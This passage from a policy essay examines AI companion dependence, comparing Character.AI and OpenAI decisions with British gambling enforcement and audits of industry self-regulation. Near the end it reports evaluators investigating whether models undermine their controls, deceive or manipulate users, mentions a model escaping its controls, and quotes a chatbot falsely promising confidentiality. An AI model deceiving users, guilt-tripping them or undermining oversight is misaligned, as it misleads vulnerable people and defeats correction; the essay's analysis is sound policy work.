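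A promise to users survives a sale only if someone can enforce it against the new owner. The November contract gave users no way to enforce Smirks and Pangs' promise to maintain safety standards. It also didn't require the buyer to keep minors out of open-ended chats, although state laws may. The court could still include such duties in its order when it considers the sale. Smirks and Pangs might withdraw if the court added too many, but that threat is weaker because Immersive Holdings is the backup bidder.

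Some users may have relied on promises that Character.AI never made. In a test by two consumer groups, a character posing as a therapist said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) quotes this exchange and argues that the bankruptcy court should pause the sale of the data and models until it knows whether the company had a right to collect what went into them. A pause would give the court time to set proper conditions, but Character.AI is losing millions of dollars a month and might not survive a long one.

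### Who decided, and under what pressure

Every known restraint at the two companies followed some outside pressure, and something limited the cost of each.

| Restraint | Pressure beforehand | What limited the cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws HH, April 2025 | Two days of public ridicule | It kept the March version's technical gains |
| OpenAI makes GPT-5 less validating, August 2025 | Users' emails and the criticism in April | Paying users got GPT-4o back within days |
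| Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors, from October 2025 | Lawsuits, news reports and regulators' questions | Minors probably cost more to serve than they brought in |
| OpenAI sets a date to retire GPT-4o, January 2026 | Lawsuits over deaths | Few people still used it |
| Character.AI leaves minors' accounts out of the sale, December 2026 | Objections from 42 attorneys general | It had already closed open-ended chat to them |

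The order of events doesn't prove that pressure caused each decision. Both companies faced so many complaints and lawsuits that almost anything they did would have come after some of them. OpenAI's employees also raised concerns themselves. They were arguing about Replika in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and its safety researchers began studying emotional attachment in 2024, before the worst publicity. But neither the debate nor the research required OpenAI to accept lower use of its main product.

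Neither company appears to have given a team responsible for users' wellbeing the power to block a release. OpenAI's tone team objected to HH, but the company released it because of its return rate. At Character.AI, Anand described the closure as his own decision, and the company has not disclosed which figures he considered. A chief executive can act faster than a committee, but he can also reverse his decision or leave the company.

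Defenders of the two companies can reply that both accepted lower use for safety. GPT-5 is their best example. OpenAI made its main product less agreeable for hundreds of millions of people, and kept GPT-5 as the default when users complained that it was cold. Turley's message in October suggests that this hurt the company. Character.AI closed its central feature to a tenth of its users. A company that cared only about engagement would probably have done neither.

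This is good evidence that providers will sometimes accept less use, but it is less useful for judging whether they would help someone like Ruth. OpenAI designed its changes mainly for people in a mental health crisis, and Character.AI restricted users by age. Neither company is known to have given up revenue from an adult because she had become dependent, as self-policing would regularly require.

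Competition makes it harder for a company to curb dependence, even if it wants to. Anand worried that teenagers would move to platforms "not taking this responsibility", and he welcomed a Senate bill to ban minors from AI companion apps nationwide. Turley was also reacting to competitors when he called for more daily users. A provider that curbs dependence alone may lose its dependent users to a rival, so it has a reason to want all providers to face the same duty and the same penalty for neglecting it.

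## What penalties on British gambling operators show

Online gambling operators in Britain already have a duty of this kind. The Gambling Commission, which regulates them, requires every operator to look for customers who may be coming to harm and to intervene. It can fine an operator that fails to do this, or take away its licence. Operators earn much of their revenue from the customers they have to watch, so their record is a good test of whether penalties can make a company act against its financial interest.

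### The duty to identify, act and evaluate

The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction*, the part of the licence code that contains the duty, requires operators to identify customers at risk of harm, act to reduce the risk, and evaluate whether the action worked. A companion provider would have to take the same three steps. Most of the current wording took effect in September 2022 and the rest during 2023, but operators had similar obligations before then.

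Operators must monitor customers from when they open an account, using at least seven kinds of marker. The examples below come from the Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2023).

| Marker of harm | Examples |
|---|---|
| Amount spent | Spending far more than other customers, or more than the person can afford |
| Pattern of spending | Binges, or large sums on payday |
| Time | Longer and longer sessions, or gambling late at night |
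| Behaviour | Chasing losses, or raising stakes after a big win |
| What the customer tells the operator | Anger, a bereavement, or hints of not coping |
| Use of control tools | Repeated time-outs, or limits too high to matter |
| Account activity | Failed deposits, or several payment methods |

A single strong marker can require action, and so can several weaker ones together. When a customer shows strong markers, the operator must respond automatically and stop offering bonuses. An employee must then review the case, and the customer must be able to contest the decision. Weaker markers call for milder measures, but if those fail, the operator must do more, including closing the account if necessary.

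Each operator decides for itself what counts as a strong marker, which creates the same temptation as letting a companion provider choose its own threshold for dependence. The Commission partly counters this by requiring operators to check that they contact at least as many customers as the published rate of problem gambling for that activity would suggest. The hypothetical companion provider with the high threshold would fail this check, because it flagged 0.7% of its subscribers when 1% were dependent.

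An operator could still reach the minimum by contacting the wrong people, or by sending the right people messages that have no effect on their gambling. The duty to evaluate is supposed to prevent this. Operators must check how each customer's behaviour changed afterwards, test their overall approach (for example, with trials), and be able to show the Commission the results.

### Five operators that missed customers at risk

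Platinum Gaming, which runs the British site of the betting brand Unibet, had to pay £10 million in October 2025, according to the Gambling Commission's *£10m fine for online operator Platinum Gaming Limited* (2025). One customer lost £5,000 within 24 hours of registering and more than £16,000 in under three months, but the company's system did not identify them as at risk. Another exceeded a £2,500 loss limit 16 minutes after registering. A third lost more than £31,000 in nine months and hit a monthly loss limit six times, but nobody contacted them.

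The Commission had already fined Platinum £2,937,599 in February 2023, partly for failing in its duty to at-risk customers (Gambling Commission, *Platinum Gaming Limited*, 2023). The second set of breaches lasted from January 2023 to May 2024 (Gambling Commission, *Platinum Gaming Limited*, 2025), so Platinum kept breaking the rules for about 15 months after the fine.

Petfre, which runs betfred.com, had a system that would not flag a customer for a second review within seven days of the first. One customer passed a deposit threshold, and Petfre made contact but decided no further action was necessary. The customer then deposited and lost another £17,900 within 24 hours, and nobody intervened. Petfre agreed to pay £900,000 in June 2026. According to the Gambling Commission's *Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited Public Statement* (2026), the company quickly drew up a plan to fix its failings but did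 not fully comply with the rule on automatic action until December 2025, about 18 months after the regulator's assessment.

AG Communications, which runs 58 websites, let someone deposit and lose £7,000 in just over four hours early one morning. A limit should have blocked the deposits, but a system error let them through, and a later manual review missed the problem. Another customer lost £6,000 in 48 hours without any conversation about safer gambling. The company paid £1,407,834, according to the Gambling Commission's *AG Communications Limited to pay £1.4m for regulatory failures* (2025). It had also set its financial alerts in euros only, so it was sometimes slow to notice people who deposited pounds, according to public statements by the Gambling Commission (2026).

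QuinnBet's system did not flag a customer who placed about 4,800 bets in one day and 7,000 the next, an average of one every 12 seconds on the second day. Its alert for heavy losses went off only when a customer deposited again after passing the limit, so someone who deposited a large sum at the start could lose far more than the limit before anyone noticed. QuinnBet paid £609,104 in August 2026, including £193,118 to remove what it had gained, according to the Gambling Commission's *QuinnBet (Gibraltar) Limited Public Statement* (2026).

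ProgressPlay, which runs 134 websites, had to pay £1 million in August 2025. The Gambling Commission's *£1m fine for online operator ProgressPlay Limited* (2025) reports that the company monitored new accounts inadequately and had no adequate way to tell whether contacting customers changed their behaviour. It describes no individual customers.

| Operator | Latest sum | Earlier sums | Did an earlier case involve customer protection? |
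|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum Gaming | £10m (2025) | £2.9m (2023) | Yes |
| Petfre | £900,000 (2026) | £2.9m (2022), £240,000 (2025) | Yes, in 2022 |
| AG Communications | £1.4m (2025) | £237,600 (2022) | No, only money laundering |
| ProgressPlay | £1m (2025) | £175,718 (2022) | Yes |
| QuinnBet | £609,104 (2026) | None | No earlier case |

Three of the four operators with earlier penalties paid more the second time. The fourth, Petfre, paid less than a third as much in 2026 as in 2022, when the regulator had also penalised it for social responsibility failings, according to the industry news site Gaming Intelligence. Its penalty in between was for features of its slot games, according to the Gambling Commission's *£240,000 fine for Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited* (2025). All of the latest penalties except Petfre's cover failures to guard against money laundering as well as neglect of at-risk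 customers.

These operators all had records of every deposit. They failed because their alerts were badly designed, their reports came too late or their staff didn't act.

Many of the failures look like mistakes, but a company has less reason to find mistakes that make it money. An operator would notice within hours if its website stopped accepting deposits, but it might not notice a broken loss alert until the regulator visited, because the fault would increase revenue. QuinnBet is a partial exception, because it voluntarily reported some of its failings and gave up money it had made from them.

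### How much revenue comes from customers at risk

The best British evidence on heavy spending comes from records of what people lost. In *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, Forrest and McHale (2024) analysed 139,152 accounts at seven large operators over the year to June 2019. They ranked customers by the amount they bet, because someone who bets heavily but wins one year is still a valuable customer.

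The top 1% of accounts provided 37.4% of revenue, the top 5% provided two-thirds, and the bottom half provided 0.5%. In virtual casino games, the top 1% provided almost 60%. Across all gambling, accounts in the top 1% lost an average of about £10,000 a year. These figures may understate the share of revenue that comes from heavy gamblers, because someone with accounts at several operators would count as several smaller customers.

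But heavy spending isn't always harmful. Some of these customers are rich, and account records don't show who has lost control. Forrest and McHale cite Australian research in which only 7% to 12% of people who exceeded recommended spending limits experienced harm.

*Gambling consumption and harm* (Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow, 2023) reviewed studies that identified people with gambling problems. In a Finnish survey, they made up 2.8% of the sample but accounted for 18.8% of spending. Only 29% of the heaviest spenders had gambling problems. Another study attributed more than 70% of online casino revenue to people with gambling problems.

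Neither figure is precise. The Finnish one depends on people's own estimates of their spending, which can be very inaccurate. Forrest and McHale describe a test in which 514 customers of an Australian betting site estimated their results for the past 30 days, and only 4.1% came within 10% of the correct figure. The 70% figure comes from account records, but it was unclear how the researchers dealt with customers who won. No British study appears to have combined reliable spending records with a good measure of harm across the whole industry. People with gambling problems probably provide a large share of revenue, but that share could be a fifth or well over half, depending on the product.

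### What a penalty costs an operator

Gambling provides real figures for the margin a company gives up by acting (M) and the expected penalty (pF), two of the terms in the earlier inequality, M < pF + L + R.

Forrest and McHale report that penalties on British operators totalled £188 million between 2017 and March 2023, or about £30 million a year. Customers lost £6.4 billion to online operators in one year, so a year's penalties averaged about 0.5% of that revenue. If the top 1% of accounts provided 37.4% of it, they brought in about £2.4 billion a year. If protecting customers had reduced revenue from those accounts by just over 1%, operators would have lost more than they paid in penalties, ignoring taxes and other costs.

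Most operators paid nothing in any given year, so an industry-wide average understates what an offender can expect to pay. Platinum's £10 million fine was much larger than the losses of the few customers described in its case. But an operator with 100,000 customers would have about 1,000 in the top 1%, and at the average loss for that group, they would together lose roughly £10 million in a year.

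The Commission has since tied penalties more closely to revenue. Under rules updated in October 2025, it normally starts with a percentage of what the operator earned from customers during the breach, from almost nothing for a minor case to 15% for the most serious. It then adds any gain from the breach that it can calculate accurately. It can also raise the penalty to deter others, or cut it by up to 30% if the operator admits its failings early. These rules are in the Gambling Commission's *Statement of principles for determining financial penalties* (2017), which sets the aim that "non-compliance is more costly than compliance."

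Whether the rules achieve this depends on how likely the regulator is to catch a breach. Suppose an operator earns £100 million a year and complying would cut that by £10 million, about half of what it would earn from people with gambling problems if the Finnish share applied. The table leaves out lawsuits, reputation, tax and the chance of losing the licence.

| Penalty for a one-year breach | Total | Chance of getting caught at which complying pays |
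|---|---|---|
| 4% of revenue | £4m | Complying never pays |
| 15% of revenue | £15m | Above 67% |
| 15% of revenue plus the £10m gain | £25m | Above 40% |

A full discount for early admission would raise the last figure to about 49%. A longer breach makes no difference if the penalty covers all of it, because the gain and the penalty grow together. If complying cost only £2 million a year, the 4% penalty would be enough once the chance of getting caught passed 50%. Fines are therefore more likely to persuade an operator to fix a broken alert than to give up a large part of its most profitable business.

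The threat of losing a licence could matter more than any fine, because an operator that loses its licence loses all its British revenue. But the Commission let all five operators keep theirs. It formally warned Platinum and ProgressPlay and ordered audits of both.

The Commission may also reduce a penalty that would endanger an operator's solvency. This protects customers from a sudden closure, but it makes fines even less of a threat to a failing company.

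### Whether penalties changed behaviour

Operators seem to have reduced their reliance on heavy spenders in the early 2020s. Forrest and McHale cite the Commission's finding that the number of customers losing more than £500 a month fell by 8%. One large operator reportedly cut the share of its income from high-spending customers from 19% to 5% in three years, though nobody published its definition of high spending. The largest operators also reported keeping about 16% less money from bets, even though they had more active accounts. They attributed the decrease to a policy of withdrawing from riskier gambling.

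If that explanation is right, companies gave up 16% of their revenue when penalties were taking only about 0.5%, so the penalties alone can't explain the sacrifice. Forrest and McHale suggest that operators were responding both to tougher enforcement since 2017 and to a government review that they expected to lead to stricter rules. An operator might accept lower revenue if it thought this would prevent a law that would cost it even more. The end of pandemic lockdowns may also explain part of the fall.

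The regulator also sees some improvement. When it announced Platinum's fine in October 2025, its director of enforcement, John Pierce, said that "industry wide progress has been made in reducing unchecked high spending". The Commission has an interest in showing that its enforcement works, but it has access to operators' data, and it made the statement while criticising an operator.

The Gambling Commission's later evidence is less encouraging. It ran a pilot in which credit reference agencies checked high-spending customers for signs of financial trouble. These customers were two to four times as likely as comparable people to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted on a debt in the past year. Operators may already help some of them, but Miller (2026), one of the Commission's executive directors, said in the speech *Ethical Gambling Forum* that "too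 many of them are being missed". The pilot doesn't show that gambling caused the debts, or how many people operators had missed.

In July 2026 the Gambling Commission decided to introduce these checks in stages. The largest operators will begin with customers who deposit more than £5,000 in 24 hours, or £2,500 for those under 25, and the thresholds will later fall. Rhodes, the Commission's director of major policy projects, expects any loss of revenue to come mainly from heavy spenders in financial difficulty (*Financial risk assessments update*, 2026). But in the early stages the Commission will take no enforcement action against an operator that fails to act on the result of a check, though operators must still meet their existing duties (Gambling Commission, *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach*, 2026). The checks should therefore improve detection sooner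 than they improve how operators respond.

Penalty totals are a poor guide to whether operators are behaving better. The sums in the Gambling Commission's (2026) enforcement headlines add up to about £44 million in 2022, £41 million in 2023, £7 million in 2024, £21 million in 2025 and £12 million by late October 2026. These totals leave out some smaller cases and include breaches that had nothing to do with at-risk customers. The Commission announced action against gambling businesses 15 times in each of 2022 and 2025, so the typical sum seems to have fallen. Failures may have become less serious, or the regulator may have caught smaller companies or become more lenient.

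The number of customers that operators contact would not settle the matter either, because a message may not help the person who receives it. Results would be better evidence, but operators have neglected their duty to evaluate their interactions with customers. According to the Commission's public statements, ProgressPlay had no adequate process for understanding the effects of its interactions, and another operator, Octopus Game, was not evaluating its interactions at all.

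Harm across the population has not clearly fallen. Gambling Commission surveys found that the share of adults scoring 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, the usual cut-off for problem gambling, was stable over three years and was 2.4% in 2025. The surveys include people who gamble in shops and casinos, and the rate might have risen without enforcement. No independent evaluation appears to have separated the effect of penalties from the effects of other changes.

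A fine doesn't reliably stop a company from failing again. Besides the operators already described, Spreadex paid £1.36 million in 2022 and £2 million in 2025. In the second case, it had not acted strongly enough when a customer repeatedly hit a daily deposit limit, according to the law firm CMS's *Gambling operators hit by flurry of Gambling Commission regulatory action*.

But these are only the cases the regulator caught, so they don't give a failure rate. Operators that improved after one fine don't appear among the repeat offenders, and the regulator may watch companies with a bad record more closely. Other operators may have failed in the same ways without anyone finding out. To estimate a failure rate, the Commission would have to inspect a random sample of operators and publish all the results, including those of operators that passed.

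### How far the comparison with companions holds

The biggest difference between gambling and AI companions is that gambling losses can be counted in pounds. If someone loses £5,000 on their first day, a regulator can tell without interviewing them that the operator should have looked into it. The regulator can also compare the loss with the person's income, and set a threshold that applies to every company. Dependence on a companion has no such unit, and hours of use are a poor substitute.

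Even gambling operators can mishandle a warning sign based on time. QuinnBet's system flagged one customer for the amount of time spent playing, but its staff reviewed the customer's finances, because they had figures for those, and decided to "continue to monitor". Staff at AI companion companies would have no equivalent figures, and might find it even easier to conclude that a user who could afford the subscription was fine.

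Gambling regulators also know more about how common the problem is. The Commission can tell an operator to contact at least as many people as the published rate of problem gambling suggests, because researchers measure that rate in national surveys with an established questionnaire. Nobody could set a similar minimum for companion providers until researchers agreed on a definition of dependence and measured it across apps.

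A gambling operator needs a licence and must give the Commission whatever information it requires about how customers use its services. This power matters because regulators found these failures through their own checks. Compliance assessments came before the penalties on Petfre, AG Communications, QuinnBet and ProgressPlay, and a site visit came before Platinum's. Without access to customers' accounts, outsiders would probably never have learned about the £17,900 loss or the 7,000 bets. To judge a companion provider in the same way, a regulator might have to read people's private conversations.

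Enforcement is also slow, even with these powers. Platinum's case took 21 months from the site visit to the penalty, according to the Gibraltar Gambling Commissioner's *Public Statement* (2025), and Petfre's took about two years from assessment to settlement. Character.AI went from its highest reported monthly revenue to a bankruptcy auction in about four months, so a similar case against a companion provider could outlast the company.

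Closing an account, the last resort, is also riskier with companions. When an operator closes a gambler's account, the gambler can no longer lose money there, although they may go elsewhere. Closing Ruth's account could cause her serious distress, so a duty copied directly from gambling might push providers to hurt the people it is supposed to protect.

Other differences make self-policing easier for companion providers, most importantly that a dependent user may be worth much less to them. If everyone pays the same subscription, losing the 1% of users who are dependent would reduce a provider's revenue by 1%, whereas a British gambling operator that lost its top 1% of accounts would lose more than a third of its revenue. M would therefore be much smaller as a share of revenue, and a modest fine could be enough to change the provider's decision. This advantage would shrink if providers came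 to rely on in-app purchases.

Companion providers also have better evidence of what is happening in a customer's life. A gambling operator may get only an angry email or a hint in a chat room, and otherwise has to guess from payments and bets.

AI companion companies also have more time to respond. QuinnBet's next-day report was too slow for a customer who bet more than £215,000 in one day. Ruth's decline took months, so a weekly review by someone who understood the signs could have caught it. Suicidal users need a much faster response, but that is a different task from noticing gradual dependence.

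A regulator could enforce some parts of the duty without a unit of harm. The Commission penalised Petfre for failing to define its strong markers, for having no automatic response to them and for leaving a seven-day gap between reviews. It could establish this from the company's policies and systems. A regulator could likewise check whether a companion provider had written down its markers of dependence, how quickly it acted on them and whether it had tested its measures, without deciding how dependent any user was. It would have more trouble showing that a provider with good procedures was still failing its users, because it would have no sum like £17,900 to use as evidence.

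## What audits of industry self-regulation have found

AI companion providers have made many safety promises that no regulator checks. Companies in other industries have done the same, often hoping to avoid stricter laws, and researchers have later tested whether they kept those promises.

| Industry and promise | How outsiders checked | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games: disclose the odds of random purchases | Inspected games and their websites | 75 popular iPhone games in Britain | 64% disclosed them |
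| Video games: label games that sell random items | Looked at each game's page in Google's app store | 100 games that sold them | 29% had the label |
| Instagram: protect teenagers with safety tools | Used test accounts | 47 tools | 17% worked fully |
| Beer: follow a code on the content of advertisements | Fifteen health experts rated them | 289 US television advertisements | 26% to 65% had no violations |
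| Alcohol: advertise to mostly adult audiences | A regulator ordered companies to hand over data | Advertisements from 14 US companies | 93% met the standard |
| Chemicals: improve environmental performance | Compared members' emissions with non-members' | 3,606 US facilities | Members improved no faster |

### Loot boxes

Many video games sell loot boxes, whose random contents players see only after paying. Since 2017 Apple has told developers to disclose the odds before a player pays. Xiao, Henderson and Newall (2023), in *What Are the Odds?*, looked for those odds in the highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain and on the games' websites. More than a third of the 75 games with loot boxes disclosed no odds, and only one automatically showed them on the page where players paid.

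Publishing the odds costs a developer almost nothing, so the most likely reasons for leaving them out are carelessness and fear that players who see them will spend less. Apple could have removed the offending games from its store, but it takes a commission of up to 30% on in-app purchases, so strict enforcement might have reduced its revenue too.

The labels in Google's store had a different weakness because they relied on developers to declare, in the questionnaire used to set age ratings, that they sold random items. *Beneath the Label* (Xiao, 2023) found that 71 of 100 popular games with loot boxes did not carry the label.

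The British games industry tried self-regulation again in July 2023, when its trade body published 11 principles on loot boxes and gave companies a year to adopt them. In *Non-compliance with and Non-enforcement of UK Loot Box Industry Self-regulation* (2025), Xiao and Lund checked iPhone games over time and found widespread non-compliance and little enforcement.

Legal requirements have worked better in some countries. China requires companies to disclose loot box odds, and in a similar survey there, 95.6% of popular games with loot boxes did so. Belgium's gambling regulator declared paid loot boxes illegal in 2018, but *Breaking Ban* (Xiao, 2023) still found them or something similar in 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there. The regulator had hardly enforced the ban, which suggests that an unenforced legal duty can fail as badly as a voluntary one.

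### Instagram's safety tools for teenagers

Instagram's owner, Meta, has announced dozens of tools to protect teenagers, including limits on who can message them and blocks on harmful searches. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who has testified against the company, tested 47 of the tools with academics from New York University and Northeastern University. Their report, *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), rated 30 ineffective or no longer available. Another nine reduced harm but had limitations, and eight worked as Meta described.

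Some of the failures were very simple. For example, a teenager could get around a block on searches for a phrase associated with eating disorders by leaving out the space between the words. One of the tools that did work was a quiet mode that turns off notifications at night, even though fewer notifications probably mean less use.

Meta replied that the report "repeatedly misrepresents our efforts to empower parents and protect teens". The company said teenagers with these protections saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

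Both sides could be right, because Béjar's team tested whether each tool could fail, while Meta described what happened to teenagers on average. A search block that a determined 14-year-old can defeat may still keep many others from finding harmful content by accident. The count of 47 also gives a minor setting the same weight as a limit on messages from strangers. But outsiders could repeat Béjar's tests using their own accounts, much as researchers tested companion apps' replies to goodbyes, while only Meta could check most of its own claims.

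### Alcohol advertising

The Beer Institute, an American trade association, tells brewers in its code not to associate beer with social success or advertise in ways that appeal to people under 21. Babor, Xuan and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the US Beer Institute's Self-Regulation Code*, asked 15 public health professionals to rate every beer advertisement shown nationally during ten years of a college basketball tournament. They found violations in 35% to 74% of the advertisements, depending on the version of the code and the scoring method.

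That range is so wide because the code leaves much to judgement. A health researcher may think an ad showing friends at a party promises popularity, while a brewer may think it just shows friends enjoying themselves, and the researcher may be too strict. A provider's rules on emotional dependence have the same problem, since even clinicians often disagreed about whether ChatGPT's replies were good.

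Alcohol companies did much better on a measurable rule, their promise to advertise only where at least 70% of the audience was old enough to drink. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered 14 companies to provide their data and reported in *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry* (2014) that about 93% of their advertisements met the standard.

Companies can follow a numerical rule without achieving its purpose. An alcohol advertisement on a programme with ten million viewers, 70% of them adults, can still reach three million people who are too young to drink. *Industry Self-Regulation of Alcohol Marketing* (Noel, Babor and Robaina, 2017) reviewed 57 studies of exposure and found that young people's exposure had grown over time even as companies got better at meeting thresholds for the share of adults in the audience. A companion provider could likewise show every break reminder it had promised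 while the number of dependent users rose.

### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association later required its members to join Responsible Care, a programme with codes on pollution, safety and other matters. Members reported on their own progress. At first the programme had no independent checks or real sanctions for members that fell short.

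In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, using the emissions figures that American factories must report to the government. They followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996 and compared each facility's toxic emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Emissions fell across the industry, so a member could truthfully advertise its progress. But members improved no faster than other companies, and some of the analysis suggested they improved more slowly.

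Members also tended to pollute more than similar companies to begin with. Dirtier companies may have had more to gain from the programme's reputation, and because there were no sanctions, they could benefit from it without changing much. A companion provider with a poor record might join a voluntary code for the same reason.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later found a worse result in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Companies chose whether to join, so this estimate depends on how well the researchers separated the programme's effect from the reasons for joining.

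### When self-regulation worked

Responsible Care did reduce accidents, according to *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013). Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants and estimated that the programme cut a plant's chance of an accident by 69%, which is about three fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants. The programme, its members and the statistical approach were much the same as in the pollution study.

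A likely explanation is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, while most of the damage from pollution falls on other people. Advice on preventing accidents helped members do what was already in their interest. Dependence looks more like pollution, because when Ruth misses two shifts, she and her employer bear the loss and the provider still gets her subscription.

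After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts, including staff from other companies, to inspect each plant. It grades the plants and shares the results with the industry's chief executives, and poor results can raise a plant's insurance premiums. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) credits the institute with a large improvement in safety.

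The nuclear companies cooperated because an accident at one could turn the public against every reactor in the country. AI companion companies have less reason to police one another. For example, Talkie's rivals may have gained users when Apple removed the app from its store.

Even the nuclear institute needed a regulator's backing. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after finding that operators had slept on duty. The institute then pressured the company's board, and the top executives left.

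### Who pays the auditor

Third-party audits, in which an outside body checks a company's safeguards, are a possible remedy when companies don't keep their promises, but auditors can have conflicts of interest too. The best evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), which describes an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

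Gujarat already required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's pollution and reported to the state regulator, which could close a plant that broke the limits. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor that reported a violation risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor. Competition had also pushed some fees below the cost of taking the measurements properly.

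The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants for two years. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 with the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The regulator assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so they earned the same whatever they reported.
3. Engineers from technical colleges returned unannounced to repeat about a fifth of the readings.
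4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system had been hiding most violations. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as they would if auditors had chosen passing numbers instead of recording what they measured.

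Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a plant had passed when it had failed. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and became more honest only where the new rules applied, so the change came from their incentives rather than from the regulator finding more honest people.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers combine different pollutants. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the middle of the range to cleaner than about 58% of plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from a regulator that knew their actual emissions.

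The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced the main ones together. A central pool would probably achieve little if plants could still pick their auditors, since strict auditors would get less work. Random assignment without re-checks might lead to lazy audits, because an auditor sure of the fee could invent readings without visiting the plant. If a fifth of all readings were re-checked, an auditor who falsified one reading at each of ten plants would have an 89% chance of having at least one of the false readings re-checked.

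More inspections alone did much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four researchers, describes a related experiment in which some plants in Gujarat received about twice as many inspections as usual. Pollution barely fell, partly because the extra inspections went to plants at random, while the regulator's inspectors had been concentrating on plants they suspected of serious violations.

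Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get roughly the same number, so re-checking a pollution measurement can expose a lie. Auditors of dependence would lack this check because they would have no agreed definition to work from and could honestly disagree.

### Whether AI companies kept their promises

Sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including promises to test their models for safety before release and to protect them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average score was just over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

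The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief copy it. Their average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers scored what companies disclosed, so a company that protected its weights without saying so would get the same zero as one that did nothing. A careful company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret.

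Companies can also keep a promise by doing very little. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and 12 did. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded those frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria were stricter than what the companies had agreed to, so the low scores are better evidence that the promises were weak than that the companies broke them.

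Neither set of promises specifically covered users' emotional dependence, so a company could have scored 100% on both without ever checking whether any of its users had become dependent.

### Whether the new assessors may examine dependence

In 2026 AI companies also promised, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI brought in METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors", which work inside the company.

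OpenAI's initial assessments concern "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", according to the announcement quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Alignment here means whether a model does what its developers intend, so the assessors are not there to study dependence. Internal use means use inside OpenAI, so the assessments don't cover ChatGPT's nearly one billion weekly users.

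Each organisation has a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and intends to test the company's monitoring again. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

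The audit closest to this subject is one planned by Transluce. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and other misbehaviour. The review might show whether the tests would catch a model that made Ruth feel guilty for saying goodnight, but it wouldn't show how many users were dependent or what OpenAI did when it found a dependent user.

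Anthropic does not appear to have asked its evaluators to examine dependence either. METR's first report from inside the company was about how much AI speeds up its research, and another evaluator, SecureBio, specialises in biological risks. METR's broad access might let it notice evidence about users' wellbeing, but would not necessarily give it the time or permission to investigate.

The companies can reasonably argue that they started with the most dangerous risks, because a model that escapes its controls could do far more damage than one that keeps users up late, and there are few qualified assessors. But OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already put wellbeing in a separate category a year earlier. It describes outside assessments of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and lists the company's wellbeing council and physician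 network as advisory groups. Advisers can tell OpenAI what healthy use looks like, but their job isn't to check its records and publish what they find.

OpenAI could extend its use of safety assessors to dependence. In September it asked assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing a risk adequately. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that assessors should ask whether the evidence holds up and whether staff followed the conditions. If OpenAI wrote a safety case for emotional dependence, an assessor could test its 0.15% estimate on a random sample of users and measure how much it changed with a different threshold.

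### Who can redact the reports

According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used it to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain which ones rested on evidence that readers couldn't see.

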